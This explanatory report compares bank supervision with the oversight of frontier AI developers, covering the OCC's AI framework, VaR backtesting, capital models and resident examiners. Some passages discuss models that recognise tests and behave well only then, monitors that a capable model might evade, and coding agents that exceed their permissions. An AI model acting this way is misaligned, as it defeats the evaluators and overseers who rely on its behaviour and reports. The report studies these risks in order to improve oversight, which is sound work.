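The OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, mostly to gather facts, according to a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources and relayed by Tolomia (2026). State supervisors published a guide for examiners on 16 September, according to Mondaq's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework*. Under the guide, examiners check whether a bank knows where it uses AI, including inside products it buys.

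The OCC followed on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54 and a framework for what it calls "super intelligence". The term is less dramatic than it sounds. Under an executive order, federal agencies now use it for what they used to call artificial intelligence, as Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains. (The OCC notes that it prepared the framework "with the assistance of SI".)

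The framework has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Much of this restates the old cycle, but two changes are relevant to frontier AI.

The OCC tells examiners to judge a system's risk by the consequences of failure or misuse rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. One illustrative method sorts uses into four tiers by factors such as how much harm a decision could do, how easily the bank could reverse it and how independently the system acts. It puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier.

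The other concerns validation. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that checking a model once may not be enough when its outputs vary from run to run, or when its behaviour changes with an update, a new prompt or a vendor's modification. Banks may therefore need to keep records detailed enough to reconstruct what an AI agent did, and be able to suspend it and reverse its actions, according to the National Law Review's summary of the framework.

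The OCC's AI examiner framework creates no new duties for banks. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) says an examiner cannot issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand for correction, solely because a bank departs from the framework. The OCC expects to keep revising the document, which Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator.

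All these texts concern banks that use AI, and none sets duties for the companies that develop it. If a bank rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the examiner questions the bank. The agencies acknowledge in SR 26-2 that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but they still expect the bank to understand and validate what it buys. The bank must then assess a system that the developer understands better than it does, which is much the same problem a government would have. It can bargain for audit rights or notice of changes, but if it wants the product, it may have to accept it without them.

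### A claim about biological weapons

Suppose a developer claims its new model gives novices no material help with making a biological weapon. Reviewers can apply the review cycle to that claim almost unchanged, although some steps are much harder than they are for a mortgage model.

It is unclear which model in the inventory the developer means. The public version has classifiers, but staff may be using an earlier checkpoint without them, so the claim could be true only of the public version.

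The next step is to establish the model's purpose, which here means defining the terms of the claim. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compared the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. The baseline matters because if a developer compares each model with last year's, every release might add only a little help while the total grows large.

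To test conceptual soundness, reviewers would question whether the evidence supports the claim. Developers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitutes such as exam questions, laboratory troubleshooting and harmless experiments that need similar skills. A model that does badly on these would probably give little help with a weapon, provided that it performed as well as it could and that the substitutes cover the difficult parts of the work. A model that does well may still not help much, because laboratory work also takes practical skill that is hard to convey in text. Reviewers with biological expertise could dispute both inferences at length.

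Then there is the data. Say that 20 novices attempt a harmless substitute task with the model's help, and none succeeds. If each has a chance $p$ of success, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 20 people that is about 14%, so even if no one in the trial succeeds, roughly one novice in seven might. Lowering the figure to 1% takes about 300 people. The developer also needs a comparison group without the model, since the claim is about extra help. Telling two low success rates apart takes even more people. Reviewers should also check whether the model detected that it was being tested, for the reasons given earlier.

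Validation needs biologists who have no stake in the launch date, have plenty of time and can delay the launch. SecureBio's review of GPT-6 Astra had independent biologists, but they had only four days, and OpenAI made the launch decision.

The tests determine the limits on use. If the developer tested the model with its classifiers on and without specialist biology software, the claim covers only that setup. Giving approved scientists an unfiltered version, or connecting the model to a tool that designs proteins, would require reopening the review.

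The comparison with mortgages is weakest for monitoring. A bank sees defaults every month and can correct its estimates, but biological attacks are so rare that a developer learns almost nothing about its model from a year without one. The developer can count blocked requests and successful attempts to get round the safeguards. These counts are useful warnings, but they don't measure how much help a novice received.

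### What developers' own documents cover

Developers already write much of what an examiner would ask for. A safety framework is a company's policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A risk report is the company's judgement, based on test results and other evidence, of how much danger remains. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

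| Step | What developers already provide | What an examiner would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | System cards for most major releases | A full list, including checkpoints and internal models |
| Purpose | Thresholds in safety frameworks | Definitions that the company cannot loosen alone |
| Conceptual soundness | Arguments in risk reports and safety cases | The best case against those arguments |
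| Data checks | Scores, methods and some known flaws | Test transcripts and training records |
| Independent validation | Outside reviews of selected claims | Enough time, and power to force changes |
| Limits on use | Classifiers and restricted access | Proof that new tools or users reopen the review |
| Monitoring | Alerts from the company's own systems | The logs, and tests of the monitors |
| Examiner review | Voluntary testing by government bodies | An official with a right to the whole file |

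Some of the left-hand entries are substantial. OpenAI slowed down over Astra's cyber capabilities because of its framework. Similarly, in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons. A cautious bank would treat a model it had not finished validating in much the same way.

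The largest gap is in effective challenge. A company writes a safety case to show that its system is safe enough, so the author looks for evidence that supports that conclusion. A reader of the safety case alone cannot tell whether anyone did the validator's job of looking for reasons to reject it. METR came close to doing that job when it criticised Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, but it could not require Anthropic to run the missing experiments.

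AI developers may challenge their own models more strongly than outsiders can tell. Internal objections seem to have influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But a single case is hard to interpret, because outsiders don't learn about the objections a company overruled. A bank's validation file should record overruled objections and the reasons for overruling them. Unless a law requires an audit, an AI developer can keep such a file private or not write one.

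### Whether bank examination is a template

Patrick Harker ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), published in September, he argued that although federal guidance had stopped short of rules for banks' AI, examiners already had tools for making sure that these systems operate safely. In its framework, published six weeks later, the OCC tells examiners to handle AI within the risk categories they already use, which is broadly consistent with Harker's argument.

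Harker was writing about AI inside banks, but Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes applies the comparison to AI developers in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*. He would give each frontier company a team of technically trained supervisors, who would run something like a bank's stress test. The company would have to show that its staff could override or shut down a system in scenarios they had not seen beforehand. Hughes admits that bank supervisors have sometimes spotted a danger without acting effectively on it, and that some government administrations have tried to replace supervisors' discretion with checklists.

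A more basic objection is that modern AI systems cannot be inspected in the way the template assumes. Juneja and Sane (2026) raise it about banks in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*. A traditional credit scorecard was a short list of weighted factors that stayed the same for years, and an examiner could read it and ask why each factor was there. Banks now rent AI models that change continuously and behave probabilistically. Juneja and Sane expect that if supervisors respond by demanding more documentation, banks will choose systems that are easy to document over better ones, or put off using AI.

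Parts of this objection are weaker when the firm under review is the developer. It doesn't rent the model, and it holds the training records that a bank could never get. It can also freeze a checkpoint for reviewers, although it may have moved on to another by the time they finish. Varying outputs complicate testing, but testers can run the same task hundreds of times and report a rate, as AISI did with Astra's supply chain attacks.

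A more serious difficulty is that these models are general-purpose. A scorecard produces one number for one decision, whereas people use the same AI model to write software, answer medical questions and plan holidays. No statement of purpose could cover all of that, and the OCC's tiers, which rank particular uses, would only partly help a company that doesn't know how its customers will use its model. Reviewers could instead validate specific claims, such as the one about novices and biological weapons, which is narrow enough to challenge. But they would not review any danger that nobody had thought to make a claim about.

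Juneja and Sane want supervisors to look at how AI systems behave, and banks to build systems whose outcomes people can observe, trace to a cause and reverse. In their example, a bank uses AI to decide which overdue borrowers a person should phone, and keeps a small share of accounts on the old method. If one group of borrowers starts to do worse under the new method, the bank notices, finds the version responsible and switches back the same day.

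That would suit many problems at AI developers, such as coding agents that exceed their permissions. These happen often enough to measure, and a company can withdraw a faulty version. It would not suit the biological weapons claim, because the first clear outcome might be an attack. Juneja and Sane reserve rules about a firm's process for cases in which regulators can't observe outcomes or the harm is catastrophic or irreversible. By that test, the gravest risks from frontier AI still need something like model risk review.

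They also suggest that supervisors collect test cases from incidents and complaints across the whole system and run them on every important AI system that banks use. This approach would suit frontier developers well. The break-in at Hugging Face began in one company's tests, and a supervisor with such a collection could have made it a test case for all the other developers.

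## Checking a firm's risk estimates against outcomes

Reviewers can debate whether a bank's risk model is sound, but once the bank has used it for a year, they can also compare its estimates with what happened. Bank regulators have tied capital requirements to this comparison, called backtesting, since the late 1990s. Economists who studied how banks responded have found mixed results.

### Why banks may use their own models

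A bank funds itself partly with borrowed money and partly with its shareholders' money, which regulators call capital. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with more of it can survive larger losses. But capital is costly to raise, and banks generally want to hold less of it than regulators would like.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, sets the international standards. Its original 1988 rules sorted assets into a few broad categories with a fixed capital requirement for each, so a loan to a solid company needed as much capital as a loan to a shaky one. In 1993 the committee proposed a standard method for trading risks too. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and in April 1995 the committee proposed letting them. It later extended the idea to loans in the Basel II standard.

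Under this arrangement, a bank can use what it knows about its own risks and hold less capital where they are low. In return, supervisors approve the bank's model before the bank relies on it and check its predictions afterwards. The danger is that a low estimate saves the bank money even if it is wrong.

### The 1996 backtest

For trading, the estimate is value at risk (VaR). A bank's one-day 99% VaR is the loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. If $L$ is the day's loss, then

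$$P(L > \text{VaR}) = 0.01.$$

A bank that reports a VaR of $10 million should therefore expect to lose more than that on two or three days a year, but VaR does not measure how much more.

To set required capital, the bank converts the figure to a ten-day VaR, typically by multiplying it by $\sqrt{10}$, and then multiplies the result by at least 3. In this example, the ten-day VaR is about $32 million and the required capital is about $95 million.

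The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out the check, in a version that the committee has since replaced. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions, the days in the past year (about 250 trading days) on which it lost more than its VaR. The count puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone and determines its multiplier. With a true exception rate of $p$, and assuming that each day is independent of the others, the chance of landing in the green zone is

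$$P(X \le 4) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{250}{k} p^k (1-p)^{250-k}.$$

This comes to 89.2% for a correct model, with $p = 0.01$, and 43.9% for a model with twice as many exceptions as it should have.

| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | Chance if true rate is 1% | If 2% | If 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.40, 3.50, 3.65, 3.75, 3.85 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
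| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3% | 22% |

The committee chose three zones because no single cut-off would catch most bad models without also penalising many good ones. In the yellow zone, the multiplier normally goes up unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The bank might blame a data error, an imprecise model, bad luck or trades made during the day, and the committee treats errors in the basic data or calculations as the most serious. Supervisors can also ask for separate backtests of each trading unit to trace the problem. In the red zone, the increase is automatic except in extraordinary circumstances, such as a sudden change in how whole markets behave.

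The committee chose the increase for five exceptions to bring a model with a 2% exception rate back to the 99% standard. But a bank with such a model gets no increase 44% of the time. If losses follow a normal distribution, the bank is reporting a VaR about 12% too low. Its average multiplier, weighted by probability, is about 3.32, compared with 3.05 for a bank with a correct model, so it ends up with about 4% less capital on average, despite the penalty. This ignores anything else a supervisor might do. Still, the saving comes immediately and the penalty later, which could matter a great deal to a bank that is short of capital now.

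### Trading losses at banks short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks take advantage of this delay. They collected VaR figures and exception counts from the filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a correct model should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter on average. The banks averaged 0.54, so their models appeared to perform very well.

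The average is misleading, though, because the models overstated risk in calm years and understated it during the financial crisis, when regulators most needed accurate estimates. Exceptions averaged 0.09 per quarter in 2002–2006, rose to 1.52 in the crisis years of 2007–2009, and fell to 0.15 afterwards. UBS had no exceptions in some quarters and 25 in its worst.

A crisis can cause exceptions even at a bank that reports its risk honestly, so Begley and his co-authors looked at which banks had them. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them at once. Greater risk-taking alone should not produce this result, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that VaR on one day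 in 100.

The models of weak banks may simply have got worse at the wrong moment, so the paper compares banks on either side of the line between green and yellow. A bank just inside the yellow zone has already incurred many of the costs of extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. These banks had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below the line. Exceptions tend to come in clusters, which may account for some of the gap, but the link with equity remained after controls for earlier exceptions.

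### Loans to the same firm

Risk estimates for loans are harder to backtest than those for trades because defaults are rare and slow to appear. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) instead used the gradual approval of banks' models in Germany. Of the 1,603 German banks studied, 45 applied to use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. While a portfolio awaited approval, the bank reported its estimates to supervisors, but they did not affect its capital requirements.

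Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two of these banks, and only one of the loans is in an approved portfolio. Both banks estimate the chance that the manufacturer defaults within a year. Behn and his co-authors found that estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22–29% lower in portfolios where the estimate determined how much capital the bank had to hold.

The lower estimates were also less accurate. Between 2008 and 2012, the average estimate for loans in approved portfolios was 1.8%, while their yearly default rate ranged from 2.1% to 3.0%. For loans in portfolios still awaiting approval, the average estimate was 2.6% and the default rate ranged from 1.9% to 2.6%. Using actual default rates instead of the estimates would have raised the capital required for the approved portfolios by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

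Banks charged higher interest on the loans in approved portfolios (8.8% on average, against 7.9%), which suggests they knew about the extra risk. The higher rates are better evidence of private knowledge than the missed defaults, which could have been honest mistakes.

The banks don't appear to have lowered their existing estimates after a portfolio was approved. The understatement was greatest in loans made after the new rules began, and the authors suggest that the rules affected how well the models worked by changing banks' incentives. The approved models were slightly better than the others at ranking borrowers by risk, so a supervisor who tested only the ranking would have missed that their estimates were consistently too low.

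All of this happened after the kind of validation described earlier. Banks had to show they had used a model internally for at least three years, and then validate it annually. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters between them, which gave them many chances to make small choices in their own favour.

### Comparing banks with each other

Regulators can also compare banks' estimates with each other before any outcome is known. American regulators collect data on large loans that several banks share, including each bank's estimate of how likely the borrower is to default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied 14,870 of these loans and 15 banks, and compared each bank's estimate with the median estimate for the same loan.

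Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. The gap between a low-capital and a high-capital bank could be as large as one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value, which is used to set the bank's capital requirement, by 33%. The pattern persisted when Plosser and Santos allowed for each bank's lasting characteristics, such as caution, which might lead a bank to both hold more capital and report higher risk without any manipulation. It was concentrated in loans to private companies, where banks have more discretion. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the loans' interest rates.

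Banks' estimates can also differ for reasons other than bias. Research published by the Federal Reserve Board found that nine banks gave substantially different default estimates for shared loans, but only a few were consistently above or below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, attributes some of the disagreement to differences between credit models. Plosser and Santos warn that if regulators compare banks formally, each bank may start reporting what it expects the others to report, which would make the estimates agree without making them more accurate.

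### The London Whale

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare funds, was over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. A Senate report quoted by Common Dreams (2013) found that analysts had judged the existing model too conservative, and that the bank "hurriedly adopted" a new one while the office was still over the limit. The new model cut the office's reported VaR by about half. According to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which relays the Senate's findings, an analyst who worked for the traders had built the model, nobody had tested it properly, and staff had to enter data by hand.

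The office's bets on credit derivatives, which pay out according to whether companies repay their debts, lost $6.2 billion and became known as the London Whale trades because of their size. JPMorgan withdrew the model in May. The magazine CFO reported that an internal task force later found the model had underestimated the risk, although one of the bank's risk committees had approved it.

Backtesting was too slow to help much. Over the roughly 70 trading days between late January and early May, a correct model would produce 0.7 exceptions on average, and a model with three times the proper rate would produce about two. Supervisors had quicker evidence, because the bank had changed its model during a breach and the change had ended the breach. The Senate report criticised the OCC for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013).

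### Inspections, floors and pre-commitment

The European Central Bank responded to doubts about banks' internal risk models by inspecting them. Its targeted review of internal models, which ended in 2021, involved 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The ECB let the banks keep their models but required thousands of corrections. The review added about €275 billion, or 12%, to the risk-weighted assets that the inspected models covered. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets adjusted for risk, and regulators set capital requirements as a percentage of them. The inspectors evidently found problems that the banks' own validation had missed or tolerated, but the review took about five years.

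The Basel Committee instead limited how much banks could gain by using their own models. Under the output floor, agreed in 2017, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If the standard figure is €100 billion and the bank's models produce €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. The floor works even when supervisors cannot tell whether the models are wrong. But it also raises the capital requirement for a bank whose assets really are that safe, and it does nothing about a bank that understates its risk but stays above the floor.

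In the 1990s Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, economists at the Federal Reserve, proposed setting capital requirements for trading risk without approved models. Under their pre-commitment approach, a bank would name its own maximum trading loss for the coming period and hold that much capital. If it lost more, it would pay a penalty.

A simplified version shows the appeal. Say the bank commits capital $C$, each dollar of which costs it $r$ for the quarter, and pays a fine of $f$ for each dollar by which its loss $L$ exceeds $C$. It will choose $C$ to minimise

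$$rC + f\,E[\max(L-C,\,0)],$$

which it does when

$$P(L > C) = \frac{r}{f}.$$

If capital costs two cents per dollar and the regulator wants a 1% chance of a breach, the fine should be $2 per dollar of excess loss. The regulator does not need to know anything about the bank's trades, because the bank has that knowledge and loses money if it doesn't use it.

This does not work for a bank close to failure, which may name a low limit and gamble because it could not pay the fine if the gamble failed. Regulators never adopted the proposal as the general rule. More recently, Sizova has modelled how a regulator could set capital requirements and penalties together so that banks report their risks truthfully.

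### Rare AI catastrophes and the rule of three

A trading desk produces about 250 outcomes a year. An AI catastrophe might happen once or never, so a developer has to count failures in tests instead. When it finds none, it can use the calculation from the biological weapons example. For a large number of trials $n$, the highest failure rate $p$ that remains plausible (the 95% upper bound) simplifies to what statisticians call the rule of three:

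$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000.

Developers can run tests on this scale. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and if a particular kind of failure had never occurred in them, the upper bound on its rate would have been about 1 in 18,000. That bound may still be too high for severe failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that performs a million tasks a day fails 100 times a day, which is tolerable if the failures are rude emails but not if they are attacks on a power grid.

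The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running one prompt 30,000 times mostly provides information about that prompt. Evaluation awareness causes a worse problem. If a model always behaves well in the share $a$ of tests that it recognises, only $(1-a)n$ trials provide any information, and the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{(1-a)\,n}.$$

If a model recognises 90% of tests as tests, 30,000 trials without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 1 in 1,000. Nobody can reliably measure the share of tests a model recognises, so nobody can state the correct bound, and running more tests of the same kind would not fix this.

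For the rarest dangers, other ideas from banking probably transfer better than backtesting. An AI version of the output floor would be a minimum set of safeguards for every model above a certain capability level, however good its test results. Regulators could also have several evaluators assess the same model, as in the study of shared loans. OpenAI and AISI disagreed about Astra's readiness to attack targets outside its task, and the disagreement was useful even though no real attack had occurred.

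As with the German interest rates, a regulator could compare what a developer reports with what it does when its own interests are at stake. If a company tells officials that a model reliably stays within its permissions but does not give it access to the company's own payroll system, officials should ask why.

### AI predictions that regulators could score

Some predictions about AI can be checked often enough for backtesting to work well.

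Developers can forecast a model's capabilities before they train it. A company might give a range for each of 50 test scores, with 90% confidence that the result will fall inside. If that confidence is justified, about five results should fall outside their ranges. Ten or more would do so only about one time in 40 if the forecasts were independent. They won't be fully independent, because a model that is stronger than expected will probably beat many forecasts together, much as VaR exceptions cluster in a crisis. The regulator would also have to penalise wide ranges, since a range of 0 to 100 would contain any possible score on a test marked out of 100. Banks already face a similar penalty, because a higher VaR requires more capital.

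Outside evaluators can be wrong too, as AISI was when it expected every model released in 2026 to fail Zero Energy. One wrong forecast is weak evidence about anyone's judgement, but a regulator that kept such forecasts for several years and across several models would learn whose warnings and reassurances to trust.

Incident rates provide much more data. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of the 54,218 replayed tasks for Astra, or about 6 in 10,000. If OpenAI had predicted the same rate for real use, the expected total would be about 630 flags per million tasks. If the tasks were independent, chance would rarely move that total by more than about 50, so a regulator could detect even a 20% error. The Basel backtest, with only 2.5 expected exceptions a year, is far less sensitive.

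Such a count depends on the monitor, so regulators should test the monitor too. Suppose a company claims that its monitor catches 95% of unauthorised actions. Outside testers could plant 200 such actions without telling the monitoring team which ones they were. If the claim were true, the monitor would miss about ten, and the chance of its missing 20 or more would be below 1%. The test would be easier than real use if a capable model could hide its actions better than the testers can, but it would still show when a monitor was failing on ordinary cases.

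Pre-commitment could work for these frequent, smaller harms. A developer would name the highest incident rate it expected and, if it exceeded that rate, pay a fine or restrict the model until it had fixed the fault. This would not work for a catastrophe, which could leave the developer unable to pay, like the bank close to failure. Even for small incidents, the regulator would need a count it could trust. A trading loss eventually appears in a bank's accounts, but an AI incident that the developer's monitor misses may never be recorded. A developer that could be fined for too many incidents therefore has a reason to keep a poor monitor, so somebody else would need to test the monitor before the regulator set the fine.

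## Examiners assigned to a single bank

Backtests depend on figures that a bank reports about itself. For the largest American banks, supervisors also keep teams of examiners who work on one bank all year, read its internal papers and question its staff. There is good evidence that close supervision makes banks safer. But examiners have missed serious problems, or noticed them and let them continue.

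### How a concern becomes an order

Under 12 U.S.C. § 481, an OCC examiner can look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath, even without suspecting wrongdoing. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) have similar powers over the banks they supervise.

Examiners visit a small bank every 12 or 18 months. At a large one, a dedicated team monitors the bank continuously and often raises matters that no rule covers, as Daniel Tarullo explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026). Tarullo, now a Harvard law professor, led the Federal Reserve's work on bank supervision after the 2008 crisis. A team reads the bank's risk reports, audits and committee papers, sits in on some meetings, and talks to managers often. When it finds something wrong, it can go through several stages:

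1. The examiners raise the problem in conversation, and the bank may simply fix it.
2. They put the finding in writing as a "matter requiring attention", with a timetable. The bank proposes a plan, and the team tracks its progress.
3. They take the problem into account in the bank's rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 and covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and hold up its mergers.
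4. The agency issues a formal order or a fine, or restricts the bank's growth or dividends.

Formal orders are public, but the earlier findings and the ratings are confidential. Depositors who learned that their bank had a poor rating might withdraw their money and cause the failure that the examiners were trying to prevent. Confidentiality also lets bankers speak more frankly. But it also means outsiders can rarely judge whether the examiners are doing their job.

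The main argument for keeping examiners' findings secret is weaker for an AI developer, because it has no depositors who might start a run. Findings that explained how to defeat a safeguard would still have to stay private.

### What examiners see between inspections

Until the early 1990s, American supervisors mostly relied on an annual examination, which showed the quality of a bank's loans on one date. But a bank can change a great deal in a year, because it can move money into a new kind of lending much faster than a manufacturer can build a factory.

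Tarullo gives an example from the original Basel capital rules, which required banks to hold capital against a credit line only if it lasted more than a year. Banks responded by offering lines that lasted just under a year, which were riskier than regulators had assumed. The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed and wrote about it. Regulators later required capital against all committed lines. Some banks now reportedly offer "uncommitted" lines while privately assuring customers that they will honour them. These lines don't appear in the banks' reports to regulators, so an examiner has to be inside the bank to find out about them.

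Banks can also prepare for a scheduled inspection. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) found that some banks' accounts began to change as an examination by a stricter agency approached, and interpreted this as window-dressing. A developer that expected inspectors once a year could similarly tighten its AI agents' permissions before each visit and loosen them afterwards.

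### Banks that get extra attention

It is hard to measure whether supervision works, because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them. Simply comparing closely supervised banks with others would make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using the Federal Reserve's division of the country into districts.

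The Federal Reserve's 12 districts follow boundaries drawn under a 1913 law, and each district's Reserve Bank supervises the bank holding companies based there. In December 2014 the largest holding company in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A $26 billion company gets the attention of senior officials in St Louis but would be one of many in New York.

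Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 confirmed the pattern. Roughly the top five banks in each district received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict. (In an earlier estimate, which the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2016) published, the difference was only 15 to 50%, so the amount of extra attention is uncertain.)

Hirtle and her co-authors then matched these top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. Non-performing loans were a 15–25% smaller share of the top-ranked banks' lending, and their earnings were steadier. The reduction in risk was larger in downturns, when failures do the most damage. The top-ranked banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. Hirtle and her co-authors estimate that 20% more supervisory hours were associated with 9–10% less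 volatile earnings, which protected a bank from default about as well as raising its capital ratio by 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

These benefits are large, but the study excludes the very biggest banks because there were no comparable banks to match them with. It therefore provides little evidence about the banks with the most intensive supervision, which are also the closest parallel to frontier AI developers. The study also could not measure how good the supervision was or identify which of the supervisors' actions helped. New York Fed staff wrote it using confidential data, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

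### A district that lost its supervisors

An unplanned loss of supervisors in the 1980s provides stronger evidence about cause and effect. At the time, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, lenders that mainly financed house purchases. In September 1983 the regional bank for five southern and south-western states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two of those who stayed with the bank were field supervisors, and they divided almost 500 institutions between them.

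Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, studied the federally chartered institutions, which followed the same federal rules wherever they were. They measured the share of each institution's assets in risky property investments and calculated

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{district}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{elsewhere}}.$$

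Subtracting the change elsewhere removes nationwide influences such as interest rates. The share of risky investments rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, depending on the controls, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. Savings and loans had so little capital that modest losses on these extra investments could have made many insolvent. Institutions in the district became more likely to fail, and their failures cost the deposit insurance fund more.

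Kandrac and Schlusche also found the pattern when they compared Arkansas with Missouri, two neighbouring states with little oil. This suggests that a change in the oil price does not explain the result, even though the district depended heavily on oil. Similar commercial banks in the district had a different supervisor and did not show the pattern.

At the start of 1986, other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week effort. The extra risk-taking stopped, even though the newcomers had no inside knowledge of the institutions.

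The case is especially useful because the system split the work between examiners, who checked the books for breaches of the rules, and supervisors, who judged whether a lender was being reckless and asked it to change. Most of the examiners stayed at first, although the number of examinations later fell by 28%. The move mainly removed the supervisors, and the rules alone did not make up for their absence. But the study compares normal supervision with almost none, so it does not show how much a well-staffed agency would gain from placing a team inside each firm.

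### Examiners who answer to different governments

American banks with state charters alternate between state and federal examiners, who use the same rating scale. The schedule is fixed in advance, so neither can choose to examine a bank because it is in trouble. Agarwal and his co-authors used this rotation to compare how strict the two were. Their working paper covered banks with assets below $10 billion between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

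Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The difference was largest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgement. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners had more bank failures.

State examiners were softer on banks when local unemployment was high, and also when their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. Agarwal and his co-authors found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. This suggests that an AI supervisor's other duties could matter as much as its rules on conflicts of interest. An agency that also had to help its country's AI companies compete abroad might be softer on them, as state examiners were on banks in weak local economies.

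Evidence is mixed on whether strict supervision makes banks lend less. In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz studied banks that moved to stricter supervisors after the government abolished a lenient agency. They found that these banks increased their small-business lending by roughly 10% on average. The increase came mainly from well-capitalised banks, especially those that had changed how they were managed. Other studies have found that tougher supervision slows lending, so the effect probably depends on the bank and on what the supervisor asks it to change.

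Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, summarises research showing that examiners' ratings contain information that public data lacks, and that this information is more valuable when examiners work on site. Weak management and controls often show up before a bank's finances deteriorate. One of the papers it summarises, which Tarullo quotes, found that examiners' standards become more permissive during economic expansions, when banks may be building up the risks that later cause losses.

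### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) quadrupled in size in a few years by taking deposits from start-ups and technology companies. It put much of the money into long-term, government-backed bonds. Their duration averaged 6.2 years, which means that each rise of one percentage point in market rates would cut their value by about 6%.

In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised its main rate by three-quarters of a point four times in a row, which lowered the market value of SVB's bonds. SVB reported equity of $15 billion at the end of that year, but the figure would have been minus $3 billion with its bonds valued at market prices. The rules let it leave most of those losses out of its capital ratios until it sold the bonds. SVB's deposits were 94% uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew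 more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

An examiner can fail to prevent something like this by not seeing the relevant facts, not understanding them, or not acting on them.

Bank analysts knew about SVB's bonds and their unrecognised losses from public information, and the examiners could see much more, so lack of access was not the main problem.

Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) examiners seem to have misunderstood the danger. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the bank's purchases of government-backed bonds had reassured them because the borrowers were unlikely to default. They apparently overlooked how much less cash the bonds would raise if the bank had to sell them after interest rates rose. Tarullo, drawing on the official reviews and accompanying documents, adds that the examiners concentrated on SVB's process for managing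 liquidity and paid too little attention to how much it had.

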